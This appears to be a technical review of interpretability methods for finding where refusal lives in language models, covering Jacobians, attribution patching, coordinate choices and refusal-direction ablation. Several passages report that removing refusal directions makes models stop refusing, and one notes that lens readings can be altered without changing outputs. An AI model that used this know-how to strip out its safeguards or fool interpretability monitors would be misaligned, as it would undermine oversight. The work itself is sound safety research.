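For Llama-3.1-8B, the method did best on the names task, where it cut the error by 82%. On factual statements it cut the error by only about 8%. In Pythia-410M, where the patches were unusually large, a single step more than doubled the error, much as two steps overshoot in the logistic gate.

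Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but in Pythia-410M their error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Using too few points cannot easily explain this, so part of the measured error may come from something other than linear approximation.

The errors also depend on the component. Attribution patching was off by 4 to 7% for a typical attention head, 42 to 45% for the residual stream, and 46% for the MLP outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding the curvature term reduced the errors for the stream and the MLP outputs to between 14% and 16%. The larger errors are a problem for studying refusal, because the refusal direction lies in the residual stream, and both patching and weight transplants suggest that refusal depends mainly on MLPs. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues were right to patch the MLPs directly.

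In Pythia-410M on factual statements, the typical head had an error of 4%, but the five most important heads averaged 69%. The two figures use different denominators, but the gap is so wide that the errors probably concentrate in the heads that matter most. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports a similar concentration in GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

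None of these tasks involves refusal. The Taylor formula applies to any smooth score, and the correction also worked when Zhang and Wang used a difference between logits, the usual kind of refusal score. For a group of MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, it reduced the error from 39% to 12%. The percentages may not carry over to refusal, because a harmful request and its harmless counterpart often differ in many words, which probably makes δ longer and the remainder larger. The test closest to this case replaced one landmark with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The correction reduced the error in the heads' estimates by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. After single-token changes, the reduction for heads was 72 to 90% across a range of models.

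Using logits instead of probabilities removes one source of saturation, but switches inside the network can still be saturated. If a model already refuses with a probability of 99.8%, that probability, like the logistic gate, hardly responds to small changes, while the logits behind it can still respond.

### The detached Jacobian

Some linear maps reproduce a language model's output exactly. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (now titled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*), constructs one with the freezing method from the section on spectra, which holds fixed the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization step, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP. Differentiating the model with these held fixed gives the detached Jacobian. Multiplying the detached Jacobian by the prompt's token vectors reproduces the model's final vector with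 a relative error of about one in a million, whereas the true Jacobian does not reproduce it.

Swish, xσ(x), shows how the detached Jacobian differs from the true one. At x = 2, Swish equals 1.76. Freezing σ(2) at 0.88 gives the linear map 0.88x, which reproduces that output, but the true slope is 1.09 because σ(x) also rises with x. At x = −1.28, Swish is at its minimum, so a tiny change in x has practically no effect, but the detached slope is still 0.22. The detached Jacobian therefore does not measure sensitivity, and its singular values are not amplification factors.

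The frozen parts may be of most interest in studying refusal. In the relay network, the refusal score is 5 × topic × intent. Suppose intent acts through a frozen factor. On a harmful prompt, the detached slope is then 5 for topic and 0 for intent, even though removing either would reduce the score to 0. Freezing the weights in attention heads likewise drops the pattern part of the Jacobian and keeps only the value part.

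Given the frozen values, the detached Jacobian divides the output exactly among the tokens of the prompt. It could show how much each word of a request contributes to the logit of "I". It would not reliably predict the effect of changing a word, because the frozen values would change too. Golden makes clear that the division is exact only at the prompt itself, not for nearby inputs, which is a much narrower claim than "locally linear" suggests.

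### Stable regions in the residual stream

There is fairly good evidence that trained models often behave like the logistic gate. In *Interim research report*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) rotated GPT-2's activations away from their original values in random directions and found that the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When he started from random vectors instead of real activations, the output began to change immediately. He cautions that the explanation may be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on inputs unlike its training data.

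Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between pairs of real activations instead. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word, blended that word's two first-layer output activations in varying proportions, and ran the rest of the model on each blend. For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or by "in", the output stayed almost constant, jumped, then stayed almost constant again. For similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a roughly steady rate. They call the regions where the output is almost constant stable regions. The jumps were absent in untrained models and became sharper with more training and in larger models.

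A harmful and a harmless request lead to different first words, so they probably resemble the dissimilar pairs. If so, a gradient at either prompt comes from a flat region and underestimates the effect of moving to the other. However, the tests included no refusal prompts, and Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as a notable exception to the pattern. Gradients could still be unreliable in a model without stable regions, since Zhang and Wang found large approximation errors in Gemma 2 on factual statements.

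Jacobians can also be measured at the jump, where sensitivity is high. The post *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* did this in GPT-2 Large and found that the MLP Jacobians were largest at the jump in layer after layer. Their effects roughly multiplied from one layer to the next, so the jump grew sharper with depth and no single layer produced it. Ranking layers by peak sensitivity would therefore tend to favour late layers, because the earlier ones had already steepened the jump.

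In the same experiments, holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference, while holding the MLP outputs fixed eliminated the flat regions. This may not apply to refusal, where attention usually has to carry the difference between prompts to another position. It did not have to here, because the prompts differed only at their last token.

Points on the line between two activations may also be unlike anything a real prompt produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features have less flat surroundings than real ones, meaning that small changes to them affect the model's output more. A Jacobian measured at a blended or steered activation could therefore reflect a sensitivity that never occurs in normal use.

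When Joad and colleagues added refusal directions at several strengths, refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts also rose and then levelled off. Directions for safety reached this ceiling at lower strengths than directions for vague requests or missing abilities. So the different directions described in the first section had nearly identical effects partly because the steering was strong. These curves are weaker evidence of nonlinearity inside the model, because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100% and has to level off even if every logit responds linearly. The same problem affects *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which steered models towards long time horizons and fitted logistic curves to a probe's probabilities. A logistic probe would produce such a curve even from a linear response.

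### Shortlisting candidates for patching

Researchers usually use gradients to rank components and then patch the top-ranked ones, so an estimate that is off by half does no harm if the right components still rank high enough to be patched. This is a good reply to much of the evidence above. An overestimate, like the one for Swish, only leads to an unnecessary patch.

Linear estimates work well for choosing which neurons to patch exactly, provided the shortlist is generous. Zhang, Zheng and Wang studied layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 MLP neurons each. Patching the roughly 256 neurons per layer with the largest estimates identified the ten most influential ones almost every time.

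Shorter lists are more likely to miss important heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang found that the top five heads by attribution patching included 78% of the true top five on the names task, but only 46% on factual statements. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score of 1.32 indicated that the estimate was unreliable, and the curvature correction moved it up to 12th. Nguyen and colleagues' shortlists of five heads could easily have missed an important but saturated head.

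The reliability score helps identify low-ranked components worth rechecking. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and about two thirds of those were false alarms.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang propose using some of the exact patches to correct the remaining estimates. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample and adds its median error to every unchecked estimate. At equal compute, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B. But adding the same amount to all the unchecked estimates leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot move a hidden component to the top of the ranking. The sample is also unlikely to include one by chance. If ten important neurons are hidden among 14,336, a random sample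 of 64 has about a 4% chance of including any of them.

For layers and heads, the simplest solution is to skip the shortlist and patch every one exactly. This takes 32 forward passes per prompt for the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 for its heads, which is practical for a few hundred prompts. The model's MLPs have nearly 460,000 neurons, so they need some kind of shortlist. Taking the gradient at several points between the harmful and the harmless activation would make the shortlist much less likely to miss a neuron because of saturation. In the logistic gate, the slope halfway along the path is about a hundred times the slope at either end.

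## Dependence on coordinates and scale

Even an exact Jacobian's singular values depend on how one measures distance in the residual stream, because each one is a ratio of two lengths. Euclidean length treats a one-unit change in any coordinate as equally large, although some coordinates may affect the model's output far more than others. Rescaling the coordinates can therefore change how the layers rank by singular value.

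### Rotating and stretching the stream

Suppose one describes the stream at every layer in new coordinates h′ = Dh, where D is an invertible matrix. A small change δ becomes Dδ, and a layer's Jacobian becomes

J′ = DJD⁻¹.

A rotation preserves all lengths, so it leaves the singular values alone, but it alters any score for a single coordinate. Take a layer that adds its second coordinate to its first:

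```
J = | 1   1 |
    | 0   1 |
```

The length of each column gives the effect of a unit change in that coordinate, which is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second. Fernando and Guitchounts used column lengths to decide which coordinates a layer amplifies. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the lengths to 1.58 and 0.71, so the first coordinate now has the longer column. The singular values remain 1.618 and 0.618. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that one compression method rotates a model's internal vectors without changing its output. According to *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), such a change has to be the same at every layer.

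Stretching some coordinates has the opposite effect on the spectrum. If one measures the second coordinate in units ten times larger, a value of 10 becomes 1, and the same layer now adds ten times the second coordinate to the first:

```
J′ = | 1   10 |
     | 0    1 |
```

The largest singular value rises from 1.618 to 10.1. Both eigenvalues stay at 1, because Jv = λv implies J′(Dv) = λDv for any D. Eigenvalues are still a poor way to locate refusal, because they don't identify layers like layer 2 of the relay network.

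The new units can also reverse the ranking of two layers by largest singular value. Let layer A add twice the second coordinate to the first, and let layer B add three times the first coordinate to the second. Their largest singular values are 2.4 and 3.3, so B ranks higher. With the second coordinate in the larger units, the values become 20.0 for A and 1.2 for B.

Stacking layers reduces this dependence only slowly. Multiplying 32 copies of J gives a matrix with 32 in the top right corner, a largest singular value of 32.03 and a finite-time Lyapunov exponent of log(32.03)/32 = 0.108. In the larger units, the corner entry is 320 and the exponent is 0.180. In general, if D stretches some directions κ times as much as others, it can change the singular values of a T-layer stack by at most a factor of κ, and the exponents by at most (log κ)/T. Here that bound is 0.072, almost exactly the shift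 we see. With 320 layers it would be 0.0072, and it vanishes only as the depth grows without limit. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (2008) draws the same distinction for physical systems, where one can reduce the dependence by running a simulation for longer.

Some researchers also change the scale from layer to layer. Nguyen and colleagues divided each layer's refusal direction by the average length of the activations there, because activations tend to grow with depth. If the direction's length grows from 5 to 20 while the average activation length grows from 20 to 100, the direction quadruples in absolute terms but shrinks from 25% to 20% of the average activation length. A researcher who can choose a different unit for each layer can produce any profile. For example, if the unit at each layer is the length of the harmful-minus-harmless difference there, the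 difference has length 1 at every layer.

The best argument for using the same units at every layer is that the residual stream is a running sum, so a vector that layer 5 adds still has the same coordinates when layer 30 adds its own.

The product g·d, the gradient of the refusal score times the difference between two prompts, doesn't change when coordinates are rescaled, so it needs no such argument. If a coordinate differs by 10 and the gradient there is 0.3, it contributes 3. In units ten times larger, the difference is 1, the gradient is 3 and the contribution is still 3.

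| Quantity | Rotation | Same stretching at every layer | Different scale at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values of a layer | unchanged | change | change |
| Eigenvalues of a layer | unchanged | unchanged | change |
| Scores for single coordinates | change | change | change |
| Finite-time exponents | unchanged | change by at most (log κ)/T | change |
| g·d | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

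This is a problem for the amplification argument because g·d stays constant across layers that act linearly on the difference. Any variation in how strongly those layers amplify the difference therefore depends on the choice of distance.

### Normalization and the growing stream

Attention and MLP blocks read a normalized copy of the stream, so a block's Jacobian includes the factor (1/S)(I − xxᵀ/|x|²) from the section on spectra, where S is the root mean square of the stream vector x. This factor comes from applying the quotient rule to xᵢ/S, since S changes with xⱼ at the rate xⱼ/(nS), where n is the number of coordinates of x. Doubling x leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so the block writes the same output. But S doubles, which halves the block's contribution to the layer's Jacobian.

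Suppose an early block and a late block each read a harm coordinate from the normalized stream and add three times its value to the refusal score. In the early layer, S is 1 and a harmful prompt has a harm coordinate of 1 before normalization. In the late layer, the stream's norm is ten times as large, so S and the unnormalized harm coordinate are both 10. Each block adds 3 to the score. But with S held fixed, the derivative of that contribution with respect to the unnormalized stream is 3 for the early block and 0.3 for the late one, and the layers' largest singular values are 3.3 and 1.2. Ranking layers by largest singular value would put the early layer far ahead, even though both blocks add the same amount to the refusal score.

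Differentiating with respect to the normalized input would give 3 for both blocks, but that derivative measures the response to a relative change in the stream rather than an absolute one.

The effect is probably large in practice. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) analyses networks of MLP blocks with random weights. Each block adds a vector of roughly fixed length that is nearly perpendicular to the residual stream, so the stream's length grows as the square root of depth. The block's part of the Jacobian shrinks by the same factor relative to the identity, so it is about 5.7 times smaller at layer 32 than at layer 1.

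In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the ratio of the size of J − I to the size of J fell from 0.963 to 0.518. If J − I overlaps little with the identity, its size fell from about 3.6 to 0.6 times the identity's, a factor of six. The match with Everett's figure may be a coincidence, because a trained stream need not grow at that rate and trained blocks differ in strength. Multiplying each block's part of the Jacobian by its own S would show how much of the decline comes from the stream's length.

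Late layers may also contribute little. Everett cites evidence that removing individual deep layers from trained models reduces performance only slightly. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that a larger residual-stream norm makes it harder for later layers to change the stream's content, although they could compensate by writing larger outputs. A layer's Jacobian can therefore be close to the identity whether the layer does almost nothing or adds a decisive refusal signal. Ablating the layer's output can distinguish the two cases.

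### Coordinates inside a head

The coordinates inside an attention head are arbitrary. A value matrix W_V turns each of the head's inputs into a short vector, with 128 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, and an output matrix W_O turns a weighted sum of these vectors into the head's output. Only the product W_O W_V affects the result. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ leaves the model's output unchanged for every prompt.

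Suppose W_V doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged. If M multiplies the first value coordinate by 1,000, the Jacobian from the residual stream to the value vector can have a singular value of 2,000 instead of 2. The Jacobian from stream to stream stays the same, because W_O divides that coordinate by 1,000. The spectrum of a Jacobian that starts or ends inside the head therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of M, while the spectrum of one that starts and ends in the residual stream depends only on how one measures the stream.

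A head's queries and keys, the vectors it uses to compute attention scores, have a similar freedom. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that a model's position encoding can restrict this freedom. In MLPs like Llama's, one can also multiply a neuron's activation by any positive number and divide its output weights by it.

Kim tested how rescaling affects rankings of heads by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights. A suitable rescaling can produce any ranking without changing the model's predictions. In 66 tests on small text classifiers, a median of one of the top three heads remained in the top three after rescaling.

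Kim used each ranking to choose 22 heads to remove from one sentiment classifier. The two sets differed in only four heads, but the model's accuracy was 94.8% after removing one set and 50.9%, about chance, after removing the other.

These results don't apply to every use of gradients. Kim points out that gradients with respect to the model's input stay the same, and that the rescaling cancels in the product of an activation and its gradient. It also cancels in attribution patching.

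The imbalance between paired matrices was also mild in the eight public models Kim examined, where rescaling by factors between 0.84 and 1.08 was enough to remove it. But some compression methods routinely rescale weights in this way, so a compressed chat model could refuse the same requests as the original and still have quite different spectra in its attention heads.

### Outlier dimensions

In a trained residual stream, a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, carry values much larger than the rest. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B was around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the most variable coordinate accounts for 59% of the variation in activations in Qwen2.5-7B, 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo 3.

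*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the very large values to a few early MLP blocks that respond strongly to particular tokens. Since later layers only add to the residual stream, the values persist through the middle of the network.

Outliers distort ordinary distance and can make unrelated directions look similar. Suppose two difference vectors both have a value of 100 in one outlier coordinate, and the remaining parts of the vectors each have length 10 and are perpendicular to each other. The vectors' cosine similarity is 0.99, but it would be 0 without the outlier coordinate. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found this inflation in Gemma models when comparing directions for negation across languages, and set the outlier coordinate to zero before computing similarities.

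A gain along such a vector is just as misleading. If a layer doubles the informative part from 10 to 20 and leaves the outlier at 100, the vector becomes only 1.5% longer, so a layer that doubled the signal of harm would look almost inactive.

Outliers also affect every other coordinate through normalization. If 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 1,000, S is about 16 instead of 1, so the derivative of normalization is about 16 times smaller even for the ordinary coordinates. The largest activations occur mostly at the first token of the prompt.

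Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, measured the gradient of the training loss with respect to the normalized input vectors to attention. At the first token, it was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. In models they trained, normalization reduced the gradient most where the activations were largest. A position can therefore look much more sensitive when the gradient is measured after normalization than before it.

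### Choosing a distance

The simplest way to correct for outliers is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that changes are measured relative to how much the coordinate naturally varies. Suppose coordinate a has a standard deviation of 100 and a layer multiplies changes in it by 0.1, while coordinate b has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the layer multiplies changes in it by 4. Then b has the larger effect per unit (4 against 0.1), but a has the larger effect per standard deviation (10 against 2). Refusal could depend on either coordinate.

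Good evidence supports this remedy for comparing probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used a cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well truthfulness probes worked on new kinds of data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that the relationship is much weaker for directions computed as a difference of means, which is how researchers usually compute refusal directions.

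It is also unclear why natural variation should measure importance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction strongly amplified by an averaged Jacobian can account for almost none of the variance in activations, or almost all of it. Dividing by standard deviations also makes the result depend on the texts used to estimate them.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* defends the division by showing that the result for OLMo 3 is the same with and without it. That is weak support because OLMo 3 has no strong outlier, so the two methods should agree anyway. In GPT-OSS, an open model with a strong outlier, the division lowered the refusal direction's similarity to a harm direction from 0.57 to 0.49, and its similarity to a direction for moral content unrelated to harm from 0.22 to 0.13. The ratio between the two similarities rose from 2.6 to 3.8, but the difference between them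 barely changed.

A result is more convincing when it holds under several ways of scaling the coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured the angle by which further training rotates the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts. The angle was 17 to 35 degrees when both models' activations were divided by the base model's standard deviations, and other scalings gave similar results.

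Comparing the refusal direction with random directions, as Mosafer's amplification score does, removes the effect of overall scale but not of the choice of units. Directions that are evenly spread in one set of units bunch together in another. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore proposes using as baselines either random vectors that vary in the same way as real activations or differences between real activations.

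The choice matters even among directions based on real activations. Moving GPT-2's current activation towards another one changed the output more than moving it along the difference between two unrelated activations. Random vectors that match the activations' natural variation can also cover too few directions, because one coordinate holds 59% of the variance and most of the vectors point largely along it.

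A refusal direction could outperform evenly spread random directions merely because activations vary a lot along it, so that result is also not very informative. Ostrow and colleagues found that the response to the directions in which activations vary most was surprisingly large compared with the response to random directions. In Qwen3-14B, it matched the response to the Jacobian lens's own directions from about the fifth direction onwards.

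A more principled option is to measure a change by its effect on the model's output probabilities. If J is the Jacobian from some layer to the logits, p the vector of next-word probabilities and diag(p) the diagonal matrix with p on its diagonal, then the squared length of a small change δ is

δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ.

This is close to twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities before and after the change. It does not depend on the coordinates used for the stream, because changing them alters J and δ in ways that cancel.

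*Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 200 messages to a bank's chatbot, each with 50 one-token rewordings. In Qwen3-0.6B, the ordinary distance between a message and its rewording had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the actual change in the output probabilities. For the output-based distance, added up along the line between the two, the correlation was 0.84. This confirms that the approximation works over realistic changes. However, the test compared the output-based distance with the quantity it was designed to approximate, so it doesn't show that this is the right distance for studying refusal.

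Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, applied the same distance inside the network to steer which form of a verb a model would use. When they used ordinary distance instead, unwanted changes to other words grew by a median factor of 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. Their method still relies partly on ordinary distance. Many directions hardly affect the next word, so their length is almost zero. Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make the calculation stable, which means the result along those directions depends on the ordinary coordinates.

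A more serious problem for refusal is that output-based distance makes every direction look unimportant on the prompts that a model refuses most firmly. If "I" and "Sure" each have a probability of 0.5, raising the logit of "Sure" by 1 has a squared length of 0.25. If the model already refuses with a probability of 0.998, the same change has a squared length of 0.002. The distance is also large for a shift from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately", although the model refuses either way, and it doesn't include effects that appear only in later words.

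The length of a small change δ can instead be measured as |g·δ|, its estimated effect on the refusal score. Using this score rather than the full set of probabilities avoids confusion between different refusals, and computing it from logits also avoids saturation at the output. But every layer then has a gain of 1, for the same reason that g·d stays constant, so the measure cannot rank layers by how much they amplify a signal.

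## Dependence on prompts and averaging

A Jacobian describes how a model responds to small changes around one input. A claim such as "layer 12 amplifies the refusal direction" therefore depends on which prompts are used and how their Jacobians are combined, and other choices might single out a different layer. These choices matter especially for refusal, because most text contains nothing to refuse.

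### Averaging matrices and averaging singular values

Take the word "kill" in two requests, one about a person and one about a computer process. Suppose that strengthening the signal for "kill" in a middle layer pushes the model towards refusing the first request. In the second, the word helps to identify a technical command, so the same change pushes the model towards answering. With two coordinates, the Jacobians from that layer to the end of the network might be

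```
A = | 3   0 |      B = | -3   0 |
    | 0   1 |          |  0   1 |
```

where the first coordinate carries the signal and counts towards refusal. Each matrix has singular values 3 and 1. In the average of the two matrices, the 3 and the −3 cancel, which leaves singular values of 1 and 0. The strongest effect in both requests has disappeared.

Averaging the singular values instead gives 3 and 1 but discards the directions they belong to. If one prompt's Jacobian triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, while another's does the reverse, the averaged spectrum is again 3 and 1, although no direction is tripled on both prompts. Averaging probably discards substantial information in practice, since Skifstad and colleagues found that spectra in Gemma-2-2B barely differed between prompts while the directions varied.

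A third option is to average JᵀJ, which records squared lengths, so opposite signs cannot cancel. *JLD* (2026) does this for a vision model to measure how similar two images look. For A and B, the method recovers the values 3 and 1 along the right coordinates, but it can't show that "kill" favours refusal in one request and an answer in the other.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that even in a plain average, token positions with large Jacobians affect the result more. For example, if 99 positions have a gain of 1 along some direction and one has a gain of 101, the average is 2, and that one position supplies just over half of it.

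### What an averaged Jacobian favours

Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians with their average in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They took 96 short texts from 16 collections, including news, computer code, recipes and contracts, and computed Jacobians at eight positions in each text, or 768 per model. When they plotted the 100 largest singular values of every matrix on a two-dimensional map, the average lay apart from the individual matrices. Their theory shows that this can happen when the matrices have the same steep spectrum but each stretches a different direction most, which gives their average a flat spectrum.

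To describe what survives averaging, let K be the Jacobian from a middle layer at one token to the last layer at a later token. For a direction v of length 1, Ostrow and colleagues define three factors:

- The magnitude a(v) is the length of Kv, averaged over texts and over the number of tokens between the two positions (the lag).
- The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is 1 if the effect points the same way at every lag. To compute it, one averages Kv over lags within each text, takes the length of the result, averages these lengths over texts, and divides by a(v).
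- The context coherence ρ_c(v) is 1 if the effect also points the same way in every text. It is the length of Kv averaged over both lags and texts, divided by the average length from the previous step.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the denominators and leaves the length of J̄v, where J̄ is the averaged Jacobian. The largest singular value of J̄ is therefore

σ₁(J̄) = max over v of ρ_c(v) × ρ_τ(v) × a(v).

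For example, suppose that a change along v moves one output coordinate by 5 and 3 at the next two tokens of one text, and by −6 and 2 in another text. The magnitude is (5 + 3 + 6 + 2)/4 = 4. The averages within the two texts are 4 and −2, and their absolute values average 3, so the lag coherence is 3/4 = 0.75. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is 1/3. Although v has a typical effect of 4, its gain in the averaged matrix is only 4 × 0.75 × 1/3 = 1.

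The formula is true of any collection of matrices, so no experiment could contradict it. Ostrow and colleagues instead tested whether the directions that an averaged Jacobian ranks highest also score highest on all three factors in new texts. They computed the average on 512 Wikipedia articles and measured the factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes, with lags of up to 128 tokens. In all four models, each factor declined steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth, and the directions were more coherent than random ones. This is good evidence that all three factors matter, though it covers only one layer and one range of lags in each model.

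They also built a task in which they could change one factor at a time. A small transformer had to predict tokens that depended on three hidden states, each moving around a ring. The tokens revealed the states only a fifth of the time, so the model had to keep track of them in between. A state that persisted longer should have a larger magnitude, and one that moved faster should have a lower lag coherence. The averaged Jacobian ranked the three states by magnitude as predicted in every training run. It also ranked them by lag coherence as predicted, except in one run at the second layer.

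To test context coherence, Ostrow and colleagues added a key that sometimes reversed how the next token displayed a state. The ranking again followed the theory, but less closely. The transformer's context coherence was lower than predicted for the two more consistent states, and much higher than the predicted value of 0 for the state that the key reversed half the time. They suggest that transformers may tend to extract information in a form that doesn't depend on context.

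### How averaging could hide refusal

None of these experiments involved refusal, so this example is an inference from the theory. Suppose that one text in 1,000 is a harmful request, and that a change along a harm direction moves the refusal score by 10 on those requests and by 0 on all other texts. The averaged Jacobian then shows an effect of 0.01. A direction that moves some other output by 0.5 in every text has an average effect fifty times larger, so it ranks higher.

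In this example, the effect always points the same way when it occurs, so both coherences are 1, but its rarity lowers the magnitude. The signal for "kill" has a large magnitude but a context coherence of 0. Adding harmful requests to the texts would therefore help with the harm direction but not necessarily with "kill".

Lag coherence could also matter, because a lens that averages over many later tokens would weaken a signal whose effect changes from token to token. For example, a refusal may begin "I can't help", and a signal that promotes each of these words in turn has a different effect at each token. Mosafer mostly avoided this problem by measuring effects only at the same token position, but a same-position lens leaves out how signals move between positions.

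There are also reasons to think that averaging preserves a good deal. In the toy task, the state that the key reversed half the time kept much more context coherence than the theory predicted, although the other two states kept less. Prosvirnin and colleagues computed their lens from only 100 ordinary texts, and it still separated harmful from harmless prompts very well in several models. Words such as "illegal" occur in ordinary text, so a model's general tendency to produce them can survive averaging. A switch like the one in the gate network, which responds to small changes only on borderline requests, is more likely to disappear.

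Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, found evidence of cancellation in trained models. Real activations fill only a small part of the residual stream, so many directions in it lead to activations that no text produces. When they restricted the Jacobian to directions in which real activations vary, the averaged lens worked much less well. Contributions from different inputs largely cancelled in the middle and late layers.

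The ordinary lens therefore owes much of its success to how the model would respond to unrealistic activations. Those responses can change without any change in behaviour. Mackey and colleagues trained a small add-on that erased chosen concepts from a model's lens readings without changing the model's outputs. So two models could refuse exactly the same requests but give different lens readings.

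### Texts, random seeds and word lists

Changing only the language of the texts used to compute a Jacobian lens can change the lens's output for the same activation. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) computed one lens from English texts and another from Chinese texts, then applied both to identical activations from 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top words on 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses computed from different texts in the same language gave different top words on only 1 to 10%.

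Many of the disagreements were between translations, as when one lens gave "London" and the other gave its Chinese name. So a count of English safety words could fall even if the model represented the danger just as strongly. Other scores are more stable. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) used a lens to score how well a model's internal state supports its answer. Changing the texts used to build the lens hardly altered the ranking of questions, with correlations of 0.964 to 0.990. Replacing the last token's activation with a summary of the whole question altered the ranking much more, with correlations of 0.161 to 0.561.

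Mosafer varied the texts for the smallest pair of models, which have 135 million parameters each. The table shows how well the lens separated harmful from harmless prompts, with 0.5 meaning chance. The figures after ± are standard deviations across random seeds, which determine the random vectors used to estimate the averaged Jacobian.

| Texts and target positions | Chat model | Base model | Seeds per model |
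|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, same position | 0.581 ± 0.109 | 0.697 ± 0.045 | 5 |
| Generic sentences, same position | 0.455 ± 0.010 | 0.488 ± 0.130 | 2 |
| Safety prompts, same position | 0.556 ± 0.026 | 0.627 ± 0.076 | 2 |
| WikiText, same and later positions | 0.675 | 0.668 | 1 |

The chat model's score ranges from below chance to well above it, but there are too few seeds to attribute the differences to the texts. With WikiText, the spread between seeds is almost as large as the gap between WikiText and the generic sentences. A standard deviation from two seeds is unreliable, and the last row has no measure of spread. Computing the lens from safety prompts gave no clear improvement, which is weak evidence against the idea that rarity is the main problem. A model this small may not recognize harm well enough for the test to be informative.

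Mosafer's early runs without fixed seeds gave scores from 0.479 to 0.828 on the same model. Scores generally vary less in larger chat models, with a standard deviation of 0.018 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.006 at 4 billion.

Prosvirnin and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling the prompts, which leaves out any variation from recomputing the lens. For the 135-million-parameter chat model, Mosafer's interval from resampling prompts runs from 0.535 to 0.624, which is narrower than the range within one standard deviation of the mean across seeds. The omission probably matters less for Prosvirnin and colleagues because they studied larger models.

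The choice of safety words adds another source of error. Mosafer rescored the stored lens readings with 200 random halves of the word list, and the separation shifted by up to 0.37. The 1.5-billion-parameter chat model kept its advantage over its base version in all 200 tests. In the three smaller pairs, the original order held in only 54 to 109 tests, so those comparisons are unreliable. The finding that refusal training lowered separation in Qwen2.5-0.5B is no more reliable, since it held in only 105 tests.

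### Whether different refusals share a location

Most studies of refusal use harmful requests, so their results may not apply to other refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal*, Joad and colleagues tested this for the refusal direction by estimating 11 directions, each from 32 prompts of one refusal type and 32 harmless ones. Repeating the estimate with new prompts of the same type gave nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain the much lower similarities between types, typically 0.4 to 0.6. Because directions vary so little within a type, repeating an experiment on new prompts of one type can make a result look more general than it is.

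They also removed each direction and tested the model on about 200 refused prompts of all types. The table shows the share of refusals that disappeared.

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of refusal (range over 11 types) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Mixture of all 11 types | 81% | 70% | 87% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the types share a common component, which the mixed direction captures. But the mixed direction was also computed with a different set of harmless prompts, which could explain some of its advantage. The results for single types are also puzzling. Removing the main safety direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in this pool, although about 65% of the prompts concerned safety or content policy and removing the same direction elsewhere in the study sharply reduced safety refusals.

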